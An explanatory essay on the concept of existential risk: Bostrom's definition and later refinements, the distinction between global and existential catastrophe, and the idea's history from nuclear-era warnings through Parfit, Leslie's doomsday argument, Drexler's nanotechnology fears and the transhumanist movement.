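# Existential risk as a concept: how it was defined, which threats were listed, and who should act on them

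## What does "existential risk" mean?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or that it will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. Commonly cited examples are all-out nuclear war, engineered pandemics, a very large asteroid impact and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. The term comes from a small academic field that developed in the first decades of this century, mostly among philosophers and risk researchers. Politicians and lawmakers have since used it too, sometimes with a different meaning.

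Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, gave the term its usual definition. He presented a paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in Palo Alto, California, and a journal published it the following year. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half of this definition covers extinction, and the second half, which causes most of the confusion about the term, covers futures in which people go on living.

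### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is an event, from an existential risk, which is the risk of such an event. The distinction matters because a risk can be real even when the event turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the people building the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide whether to go ahead could not rule out that outcome with what they knew then.

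"Global catastrophe" is a much wider category. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and his co-editor, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, use it loosely for anything that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. They suggest that ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars of damage would be too little to qualify, while ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars would be enough. They deliberately leave the range between those figures vague. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), reports that the Global Challenges Foundation uses a much higher threshold of a tenth of the world's population. That is now about 800 million people, some eighty times the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković consider enough.

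By the lower threshold, global catastrophes have happened repeatedly. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the influenza of 1918, the famine of the Great Leap Forward and both world wars, among others. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, according to *Existential Risk*, a website for general readers from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Existential catastrophes are a small, extreme subset of global catastrophes, and human extinction is one of several kinds of existential catastrophe.

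### Four cases

Four imagined disasters show where the boundaries run.

| Case | Global catastrophe? | Existential catastrophe? | Human extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity | Yes | No | No |
| A nuclear war, after which civilisation recovers | Yes | No | No |
| A world tyranny that never ends | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humanity dies out early and leaves no successor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

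The pandemic would be far worse than the influenza of 1918, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people, according to estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh gives. Yet more than seven billion people would survive, roughly the world population of the mid-2010s, and their cities, farms and libraries would still be standing. Bostrom calls such harm "endurable" because the victims can recover from it or find ways of living with it. "Terminal" harm, by contrast, destroys its victims or cripples them beyond repair. Calling the pandemic endurable assumes that nothing worse follows from it. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes afterwards, through the breakdown of social order.

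Whether a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe depends on whether civilisation recovers as well as on how many people die, so the answer may not be clear when the fighting stops. One modelling team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, largely because smoke in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. If the higher figure is right and the survivors rebuild over a few centuries, the war would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. If the same number die but the survivors sink to subsistence farming and advanced civilisation never returns, the war would resemble a case that Greaves gives as an example of an existential catastrophe without extinction.

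People therefore judge whether a risk is existential from what they know beforehand, even though they cannot yet see whether the event itself will prove to be existential. Bostrom argues that a large nuclear war carries an existential risk even if humanity would probably recover, because no one can be sure that it would. In 2002 he wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, by contrast, posed no existential risk because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

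*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), objects that the word "permanently" excludes a disaster that leaves a civilisation in ruins for millions or even billions of years before it recovers. Taken literally, the definition does exclude such a disaster, but it is hard to believe that anyone planning for these risks would treat it differently from a permanent collapse.

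### Why an endless tyranny counts

A cruel world government is an existential catastrophe only if humanity can never recover from it. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style regime that lasts for a decade as an endurable disaster, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. He worries about a regime that might never fall because its surveillance or mind-control technology is good enough to defeat every revolt. Such a regime could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, and the population could be as large as today's. The loss is everything that later generations would otherwise have done, including any reform that would have freed them. The Future of Humanity Institute compares this to a life sentence in prison or severe brain damage, which leaves a person alive but takes away most of the life they could have led.

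A regime that humanity survives can count as an existential catastrophe for two reasons, which do not always apply together. The first is lost welfare. Greaves describes a tyranny under which most future people live in very bad conditions, so that total human welfare falls enormously. The second is lost potential. Bostrom uses the example of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel, in which most citizens are content, and objects that such a regime might keep humanity permanently below the level it could reach. A reader may find the first reason obvious and the second doubtful, because deciding what counts as "potential" requires a judgement about what is worth becoming. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative.

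Greaves notes that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain it was permanent, however likely that seemed. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that in fact destroys most of the value of the future, the observer could say only that one had probably happened.

Extinction is the clearest of the four cases, but Greaves restricts the concept to premature extinction, since humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. She also argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if our descendants, or other beings that replace us, have the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that make human survival matter. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" allows for such successors.

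Not everyone agrees that early extinction would be enormously bad. Some ethicists think it is unclear whether people who never come to exist have lost anything. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and a few writers think animals would be better off without us. Greaves observes that people who hold such views may still dread a permanent technological tyranny. That is a good reason to keep the wider concept of existential risk, which gives them something to discuss with those who fear extinction most.

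American law defines existential risk more narrowly. In December 2022 Congress added a definition to the U.S. Code (2022) that covers only the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". The same statute defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Endless tyranny would be a global catastrophic risk under the statute but an existential risk under Bostrom's definition.

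### Four background ideas

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited mental ability. Bostrom was active in the transhumanist movement when he wrote his paper, which was published in a transhumanist journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

Bostrom imagined a society of posthumans, possible future beings with much greater intellectual and physical abilities and much longer lives than present humans, and thought we might one day become them. He counts this possibility as part of humanity's potential, and in 2013 he wrote that closing it off forever might itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who would rather leave human nature as it is can still fear extinction and permanent tyranny, but will not always agree with him about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

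To compare uncertain prospects by expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. When the whole human future is at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk can have a very large expected value. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then have an expected value of 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million.

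The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on its inputs. Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that the life of someone not yet born counts as much as the life of someone already alive. He presents these as simplifications and admits that there are unsolved problems in reasoning about extremely small probabilities. Someone who rejects either assumption may still want to prevent extinction for the sake of the eight billion people alive now, but cannot use this calculation to reach the figure of a hundred million.

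In 2002, Bostrom described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, meaning a benefit that reaches everyone in the world whether or not they paid for it. If one country deflected an asteroid, for example, it would also save the countries that had contributed nothing, so each country is tempted to let others pay. Bostrom later added that the problem is worse than with most public goods, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot offer to share the cost.

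### A short chronology

- 1955: Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other intellectuals sign a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.
- 1986: The American engineer K. Eric Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, about the promise and dangers of molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which might copy themselves.
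- 1996: The philosopher John Leslie publishes *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction.
- 1998: Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
- 2001–02: Bostrom presents and then publishes the paper that defines existential risk.
- 2008: Bostrom and Cirkovic publish their collection on global catastrophic risks. Seth Baum (2009), who reviewed it, remarked that earlier works on the subject had each had a single author, whereas this one brought together twenty-five.
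- 2013: Bostrom publishes a revised account of the concept in the journal *Global Policy*.
- 2020: The philosopher Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*, which makes the case for reducing existential risk from longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.
- 2026: The broad definition from philosophy and the extinction-only definition in American law remain in use side by side.

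This history involves three questions. The first is what the term covers, and in particular how much a person must believe about humanity's proper future in order to use it. The second is which threats belong under it, since lists from the 1990s differ a good deal from those of the 2020s. The third is whether states acting together, small groups, or individuals acting alone should deal with these threats.

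## Who wrote about human extinction before the term existed?

Stories about the end of the world are very old, but somebody usually survives in them, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in the next cosmic cycle. The idea that natural causes could end humanity for good, while the rest of the universe carried on, is much more recent. Beard and Torres (2024) give four reasons why it came so late in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

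### What people had to believe first

For a long time naturalists did not accept that species die out. The seventeenth-century English naturalist John Ray supposed that unknown creatures found as fossils still lived in some unexplored region. Around 1800 the French zoologist Georges Cuvier made that explanation very hard to maintain by showing that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, animals too big for explorers to have overlooked.

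Even then, a reader of Cuvier could think that humans were exempt from extinction because they stood apart from nature. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, which he published in 1859, removed most of the grounds for that belief. Religion was another obstacle, since people who expected God to decide how history ended had little reason to study other endings. Some thinkers also found comfort in astronomy, because losing the minds on Earth would matter less if the universe were full of others. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast's summary of one historian's work, reports that Immanuel Kant was ready to bet all his earthly goods that there was life on at least one other visible planet.

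The last obstacle was the lack of a known cause of extinction. The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists worked out in the 1850s, implied that the sun would eventually burn out, but that was too remote to be a practical concern. Until the second half of the twentieth century, according to Beard and Torres, scientists agreed on no other process that could kill everyone.

Poets and novelists wrote about human extinction before the term existed. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), which probably drew on the gloomy weather after the eruption of Mount Tambora, imagines a lifeless Earth. Byron also reportedly discussed with friends how people might defend themselves against an approaching comet by using steam power to hurl rocks at it. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows the sole survivor of a worldwide plague in the late twenty-first century. In H. G. Wells's *The Time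 Machine* (1895), the hero travels thirty million years ahead to a cold and almost empty Earth. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) describes atomic weapons three decades before anyone built one.

### Einstein, Russell and the bomb

Albert Einstein did not at first believe that atomic weapons could end humanity. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, from October 1945, he guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the world's people but would leave enough thinkers and books to restore civilisation. He still proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hand all their military strength to a world government, and that the Soviet Union write the first draft of its constitution to ease Soviet distrust. Einstein admitted that he feared such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. Bostrom later counted a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe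 in its own right, which makes the trade-off harder than Einstein suggested.

The hydrogen bomb changed Einstein's estimate of the danger. After President Truman announced that the United States would develop one, Einstein (1950) wrote in *Arms Can Bring No Security* that it had become technically possible to end all life on Earth by radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere. He now asked for a "supra-national judicial and executive body" with power to settle questions directly affecting the security of nations. He expected less from weapons inspections, and thought that any institution would depend on mutual trust. He did not explain how two governments racing to build the bomb would come to trust each other.

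Other scientists tried to reach governments through the public. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) reports that the founders saw public pressure as the key to responsible politics. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the project's scientists, drew the Doomsday Clock for the magazine's cover in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The editor moved the hands from seven minutes to three after the first Soviet test in 1949. In January 2026 the magazine's board set them at 85 seconds, the closest yet. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) asked American, Russian and Chinese leaders to take the lead and citizens to insist that they do. The board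 sets the clock by judging several dangers together, and its minutes can't be converted into a probability.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to issue a warning with more authority than a magazine article would have, so in February 1955 he wrote to Einstein proposing a joint statement by eminent scientists. Einstein signed it shortly before he died that April. Russell presented *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) in London on 9 July, with eleven signatures.

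The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 distinguished a war from which humanity could recover from one that would end it, much as Bostrom later would. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries. But nobody knew how far the fallout from many hydrogen bombs would spread, and the best authorities thought that such a war "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto did not call this outcome certain, but warned of it because no expert could rule it out.

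The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked scientists to meet and governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. It said that a ban on hydrogen bombs would help to reduce tension but would not be enough, because both sides would start building them again as soon as fighting broke out. War itself had to be abolished, and that would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added a note that everyone must agree to these limitations. The manifesto contains no design for a world government, and its closing resolution only urges governments to settle disputes peacefully, which is much less than Einstein had asked for ten years earlier.

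The scientists met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued since. Beard and Bronson credit them with keeping communication open between the two blocs and with background work for the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Governments had their own reasons for signing, so it is hard to say how much the meetings contributed. Russell also helped to found the Committee of 100, a British group that practised civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, and he called it "a complete mistake" to think that private people could do nothing about government policy. He still expected governments to do the disarming, but with crowds of citizens forcing them to.

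### Darkness from asteroids and from burning cities

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had measured iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Its concentration was about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. From this they inferred that the asteroid was about ten kilometres across. They argued that the impact threw up enough dust to darken the sky for several years, killing plants first and then the animals that depended on them. Their paper described how a single event could kill on every continent, though it made no appeal to governments or the public. In 1991 geologists identified a crater of the right age and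 size in Mexico.

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in the journal *Science* in December 1983. They used models developed for volcanic eruptions to estimate how smoke from a nuclear war might darken the sky. Burning cities produce black smoke, which absorbs sunlight high in the air and leaves the ground cold. For many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, the models gave light levels of a few per cent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C. About 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the explosive power in the American and Soviet arsenals, might be enough to cause months of frost if the bombs fell on major cities.

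Sagan (1983) took the findings to policymakers in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*. He quoted a group of forty biologists who could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads and asked all the nuclear powers to bring the world total below it. The two superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads. He also argued that a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker within days or weeks. If so, each side had a selfish reason to disarm and would need less of the trust that Einstein had asked for.

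The physics was less settled than Sagan suggested. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, also in *Foreign Affairs*, reported that models with a more realistic atmosphere and oceans gave much milder cooling, and they judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable. Turco, Toon and colleagues from the original team disagreed, writing in *Climate and Smoke* in 1990 that the corrections had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed little. Even on the milder estimates, harvests could fail and very many people could starve, though the case for extinction was always weaker.

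### Parfit's three outcomes

Sagan's article also contains an early estimate of how much worse extinction would be than a war that killed several hundred million people. Some people had told him it would be only about ten times worse. He replied by counting the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay at its size at the time, that people would live for about a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, like a typical successful species. Some 500 trillion people would then be still to come, which made extinction about a million times worse than the smaller war.

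A year later, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this idea at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the first war and the second.

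Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. Most people's answer fits the death toll. With about 4.8 billion people alive in 1984, the first war would kill roughly 4.75 billion, and the second would kill another 48 million. But civilisation was only a few thousand years old, and the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. The 48 million survivors could in time restore what the war destroyed, whereas if they died too, nearly all of human history would never take place.

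Parfit expected two kinds of people to agree with him. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would regret all the happy lives that never began. People who care more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress would regret that these had stopped so near their beginning. His argument does not work for someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing. It also assumes that the survivors of the first war could rebuild. If they never could, that war would already have caused most of the loss.

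### Leslie and the doomsday argument

The science fiction writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov surveyed possible catastrophes in a popular book in 1979. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, wrote the first philosophical survey, *The End of the World* (1996). In it, he listed threats ranging from nuclear war to the self-copying machines that Drexler had described, and argued that people ought to keep humanity going. Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. He also thought that people should raise whatever estimate they started with, because of an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter devised and Leslie did more than anyone to develop.

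The doomsday argument starts from a person's place in the order of human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two futures are possible. In one, humanity ends early, after 200 billion births. In the other it lasts until 200 trillion people have lived. Someone who thinks that early extinction has a 1 per cent chance, and who treats themselves as a random member of the human race, should reason like this:

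| | Humanity ends early | Humanity lasts |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Probability at the start | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of having any particular place | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Probability after taking one's place into account | 91% | 9% |

A place near the 100 billionth is a thousand times more probable in the short history than in the long one. By Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, the starting odds of 1 to 99 for the short history become 1,000 to 99, or about 91 per cent. Leslie did not conclude that people should give up, because the result depends on the starting probability, which precautions can change. If they cut it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the result falls to about 50 per cent.

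The disputed step in the doomsday argument is the random sampling. Leslie defended it by imagining an experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others receive them in a later one. A recipient who does not know which century it is should bet on the later one, because 5,000 of the 5,003 recipients would win that bet. But everyone in the experiment knows that both groups will exist, while the doomsday argument is about whether the later trillions of humans will exist.

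The Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed a correction in 1992. He thought people should also treat their own existence as evidence, and a long history offers a thousand times as many chances to exist. That factor exactly cancels the one in the doomsday argument, and the probability returns to 1 per cent. Leslie rejected the correction. Bostrom, who defended the doomsday argument against two critics in the journal *Mind* in 1999, later pointed out a strange consequence of Dieks's rule, which is that cosmologists would have to favour whichever theory predicts more observers, almost regardless of the other evidence. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Basing a policy on the 91 per cent would be unwise, and the calculation does not identify which threat to guard against.

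### Two histories and an objection

Historians took up the subject much later, and they disagree about when the idea of human extinction began. Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) describes the idea as a discovery of modern thought, distinct from religious prophecy. In his account, Enlightenment thinkers learned to separate what the universe contains from what would be good for it to contain. They then learned from geology that whole forms of life had disappeared, and probability theory gave them a way to reason about events that had never happened.

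Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, divides the same history into five "existential moods", or general outlooks on whether and how humanity could die out. For most of Western history, people thought humanity was indestructible. In the 1850s, thermodynamics led them to expect a distant, unavoidable end. After 1945 they feared that humanity would destroy itself, and the work on impacts in the 1980s made them fear that nature might suddenly do so too. The latest mood, from around the turn of the century, is that the worst dangers are still to come. Torres attributes these shifts mainly to the loss of religious belief and the discovery of new ways everyone could die.

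Moynihan and Torres are partly answering different questions. Moynihan looks for the first people who could form the idea of human extinction, and a handful of eighteenth-century thinkers are enough to show that. Torres asks when many people took the idea seriously, which puts the turning points later. Torres's account is more useful for the history of action, because organised appeals to governments came only after scientists could point to a mechanism.

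Harper (2021) complains in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. Eugenics was a movement that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and several of its British supporters between the wars wrote about the fate of civilisation or the species. Harper cites the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Ronald Fisher, the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller and the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself". Moynihan discusses Haldane, but describes his eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution".

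This is a fair criticism of the book, but it has little bearing on whether the dangers are real, and Harper does not accuse present-day researchers of bad intentions. Some of his examples also concern the decay of civilisation or the birth rate of the poor rather than human extinction. But the overlap extends beyond the writers he names. Hermann Muller, who showed that radiation causes mutations and later signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, proposed in a 1935 book that women volunteer to bear children by artificial insemination from outstanding men.

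## How did the idea take shape among transhumanists?

Bostrom wrote within a movement whose members hoped for longer lives, better minds and the settlement of space. Fear of extinction had accompanied that hope since before the Second World War. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier trace the movement's politics back to British scientists of the 1920s and 1930s. One of them, J. B. S. Haldane, wanted people to control their own evolution partly so that humanity would not go "the way of the dodo and the kiwi". Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. By the 1980s the centre of the movement had shifted to the United States, where its members talked and worried less about heredity and more about computers and very small machines.

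### Drexler's replicators and shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described an "assembler", a microscopic machine that would build things by putting atoms in place one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself. Drexler calculated that if each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Assemblers in a bottle of chemicals would soon run out of raw material, but Drexler warned that outdoors, those able to use living matter might reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

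He thought careful engineers could prevent accidents of this kind. He worried more about people releasing replicators on purpose, and proposed "active shields" as a defense. These would be microscopic machines, spread through the environment, that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. Their designers would make them unable to do anything but defend.

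The plan works only if the shield comes before the attack. Drexler therefore wanted cooperating democracies to stay ahead in the technology, and wanted early assemblers confined to sealed laboratories. Bostrom took up the same problem but had less faith in the solution. In *What Is Transhumanism?* (1998, slightly revised in 2001), he doubted whether an adequate defence was possible, since attackers might have a decisive advantage. In his 2002 paper, he expected a destructive replicator to be considerably easier to build than a shield, so that for a time the world would have the replicator but no shield.

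Nobody has yet built an assembler, but Drexler's argument applies to any technology that spreads easily, could let a single group kill everyone, and takes longer to defend against than to turn into a weapon. Transhumanists could later apply it to engineered viruses with few changes.

Bostrom's audience in Palo Alto had been thinking about extinction for some time before he arrived. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. It promoted the technology and gave people a place to discuss its dangers. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites a dialogue on dangers that Drexler wrote for the institute in 1988, a paper on regulation from 1989, and a talk on global security at the institute's 1995 conference. Mark Gubrud argued at another of its conferences that nanotechnology would encourage arms races and first strikes even more than nuclear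 weapons had. In 2000 Robert Freitas estimated limits on how replicators could consume the biosphere, and the institute issued safety guidelines for engineers.

### The extropians and a rival association

Max More and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 while they were graduate students at the University of Southern California. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growing intelligence, order and vitality. They added a mailing list in 1991 and then an institute, which held its first conference in 1994. By the early 1990s More had reduced their creed to five principles. The first, "Boundless Expansion", meant more intelligence, unlimited lifespan and endless growth into the universe. The third was "Dynamic Optimism", and the fifth, "Spontaneous Order", expressed the founders' libertarian politics.

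Hughes (2002) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that most extropians did not take talk of catastrophe very seriously. He writes that members of the list occasionally discussed catastrophes but generally dismissed them as easy to fix or acceptable given the rewards. Some did not think the end of humanity would be much of a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave the main speech at the 1994 conference, expected robots to replace people, who would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

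Hughes wanted transhumanists to adopt democratic politics and was arguing against the extropians, so his description should be read with some caution. Drexler also spoke at the 1994 conference. More and Tom Bell later helped write a declaration that called human extinction a tragedy, and Bostrom sent his paper on the subject to the extropians' own list. It seems that a minority on the list worried about extinction and that most of the others didn't object.

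The World Transhumanist Association grew out of this circle. In *Announcement*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list on 2 February, Bostrom (1998) invited people to join. Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, wrote that the association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". It would publish a journal, hold conferences and tell the public about "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies it favoured. Hughes describes the association as politically broader than the extropians, with more Europeans and academics.

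Risk was still one topic among many in Bostrom's 1998 article. The article listed ten prospects that readers would soon hear about, and "Extinction of intelligent life" came seventh, between greatly extended lifespans and the spread of the internet. In a postscript of September 2001, Bostrom said that his attention had moved towards obstacles and downsides, and he now called planning to minimise the destructive use of technology "a central concern".

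### The Declaration in 1998 and 2009

The association's founding statement went through several drafts in public. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, which Bostrom (1998) circulated on 27 March, already had the passage on extinction in its fifth article. Tom Bell objected to a different article, which described transhumanism as politically neutral. He pointed out that a movement that defends scientific research must oppose any party that wants to ban it. He added that the text stated policy, not principle. Bostrom (1998) replied three days later with new wording and suggested calling the text a declaration instead. On 8 April, Bostrom (1998) told the list in *Transhumanist Declaration* where to find the version that would "have to do for now".

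The fifth article of that declaration describes two possible tragedies. One is that the benefits of technology fail to appear because of "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". The other is that intelligent life goes extinct through a war or accident involving advanced technologies. The finished text changes neighbouring phrases from the March version and drops the word "enormous" from the description of the benefits, but it leaves the sentence on extinction unchanged.

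The board of the association, renamed Humanity+, adopted the current text of *The Transhumanist Declaration* in March 2009. Several people and organisations had by then altered the original, which Humanity+ still credits to a group of 22 authors (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998).

| | 1998 text | 2009 text |
|---|---|---|
| The loss it fears | Extinction of intelligent life | Extinction, and also "the loss of most, or even all, of what we hold valuable" |
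| The causes it names | A disaster or war involving advanced technologies | Above all, misuse of new technologies |
| What the fifth article demands | That planners take dramatic technological progress into account | Urgent priority and heavy funding for "Reduction of existential risks" and three other aims |
| Warning against bans | In articles 3 and 5 | None |
| Duties to future generations | None | In article 6 |

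The three other aims in the 2009 article are preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom. Existential risk comes first in the list, but the article does not rank it above the others. The 1998 text named a danger without asking anyone to spend money on it. It also treated excessive caution as a tragedy of the same kind as extinction. The 2009 text drops that comparison, although its last article still defends each person's freedom to use enhancement technologies.

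Hughes printed the older wording in March 2002, the month Bostrom's paper came out, so the new phrase entered the Declaration within the next seven years. The broader description of the loss also resembles the second half of Bostrom's definition. The movement most likely took both from his paper, though no surviving draft proves it.

### From Palo Alto to the journal

The phrase "existential risk" is harder to trace. It does not occur in the 1998 drafts of the Declaration. In July of that year, while the association was preparing a list of frequently asked questions, Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, added a question about dangers at the suggestion of Michael Nielsen, a member of the discussion. Bostrom (1999), in *The FAQ is completed!*, announced the finished list of more than 15,000 words the next February. Bell and Taillandier quote a phrase from it about "species-destroying scenarios", which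 expresses the fear of extinction without using the term "existential risk".

The earliest dated use of the term found so far is in a message that Bostrom sent to the extropians' list on 12 May 2001, with a link to the paper he had just presented at Foresight. An earlier one may well exist in a decade of messages or in the long FAQ. Around the same time, Bostrom asked for comments on the paper in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, an undated notice on Foresight's website. He wrote there of "what I call 'existential risks'", which sounds as if he was introducing his own term. He also wondered whether the paper might become a white paper for the institute.

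The abstract in Bostrom's message of May 2001 mentions only nanotechnology and machine intelligence by name, while the published abstract adds nuclear holocaust as a threat that everyone knows. The early abstract also refers to ruining "the potential of human civilization", where the published paper has destroying the potential of "Earth−originating intelligent life". The later wording leaves more room for successors who are not human.

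Bostrom planned to give the talk again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he added a note to the paper saying that American defence priorities had moved in the direction he recommended, though not far enough. The paper was published in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the renamed journal of the World Transhumanist Association, whose board Bostrom chaired. Oxford's record lists the paper as peer reviewed, and Bostrom thanks several anonymous referees in it. But a philosopher not involved in transhumanism would probably not have come across it there.

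In the acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks thirteen people by name for comments, which gives a better idea of who was taking part in the conversation. Among them were Freitas and Gubrud, who had written on the dangers of nanotechnology. Robin Hanson, an economist, was a regular on the transhumanist lists, and Brian Atkins had helped to found the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with advanced AI. John Leslie and the physicist Ken Olum had both worked on the doomsday argument. Bostrom also thanks Milan Ćirković, later his co-editor.

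Bostrom names six more people with whom he had discussed the subject, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose and the computer scientist Bill Joy. In a magazine essay in 2000, Joy had urged researchers to give up some of the technologies that transhumanists wanted. Bostrom's acknowledgment doesn't mean they agreed with him, and he and Joy disagreed about what to do. But the people he names have more varied backgrounds than the paper's place of publication suggests. None of them was included as a diplomat or government representative, although the paper later discusses what states should do.

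### Did fear replace hope?

Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* is the most detailed history of how transhumanists imagined the future. She argues that the idea of a posthuman future has changed with the scientific, moral and political stories that people told about it. In some, technology brings a revolution. Others describe gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, or a long effort to protect intelligence and civilisation from existential risk.

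Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, connects such visions with different beliefs about who makes history. She distinguishes Promethean, spontaneous and scalar conceptions of the future. The forces that drive history in them include the free individual who remakes himself with technology, the market's ordering of scattered knowledge, and the rational summing of everyone's interests over the long term. Bostrom's expected-value calculations belong with the last of these. On this reading, he shifted the movement's concern from protecting each person's freedom to grow to protecting the combined interests of everyone who might ever live.

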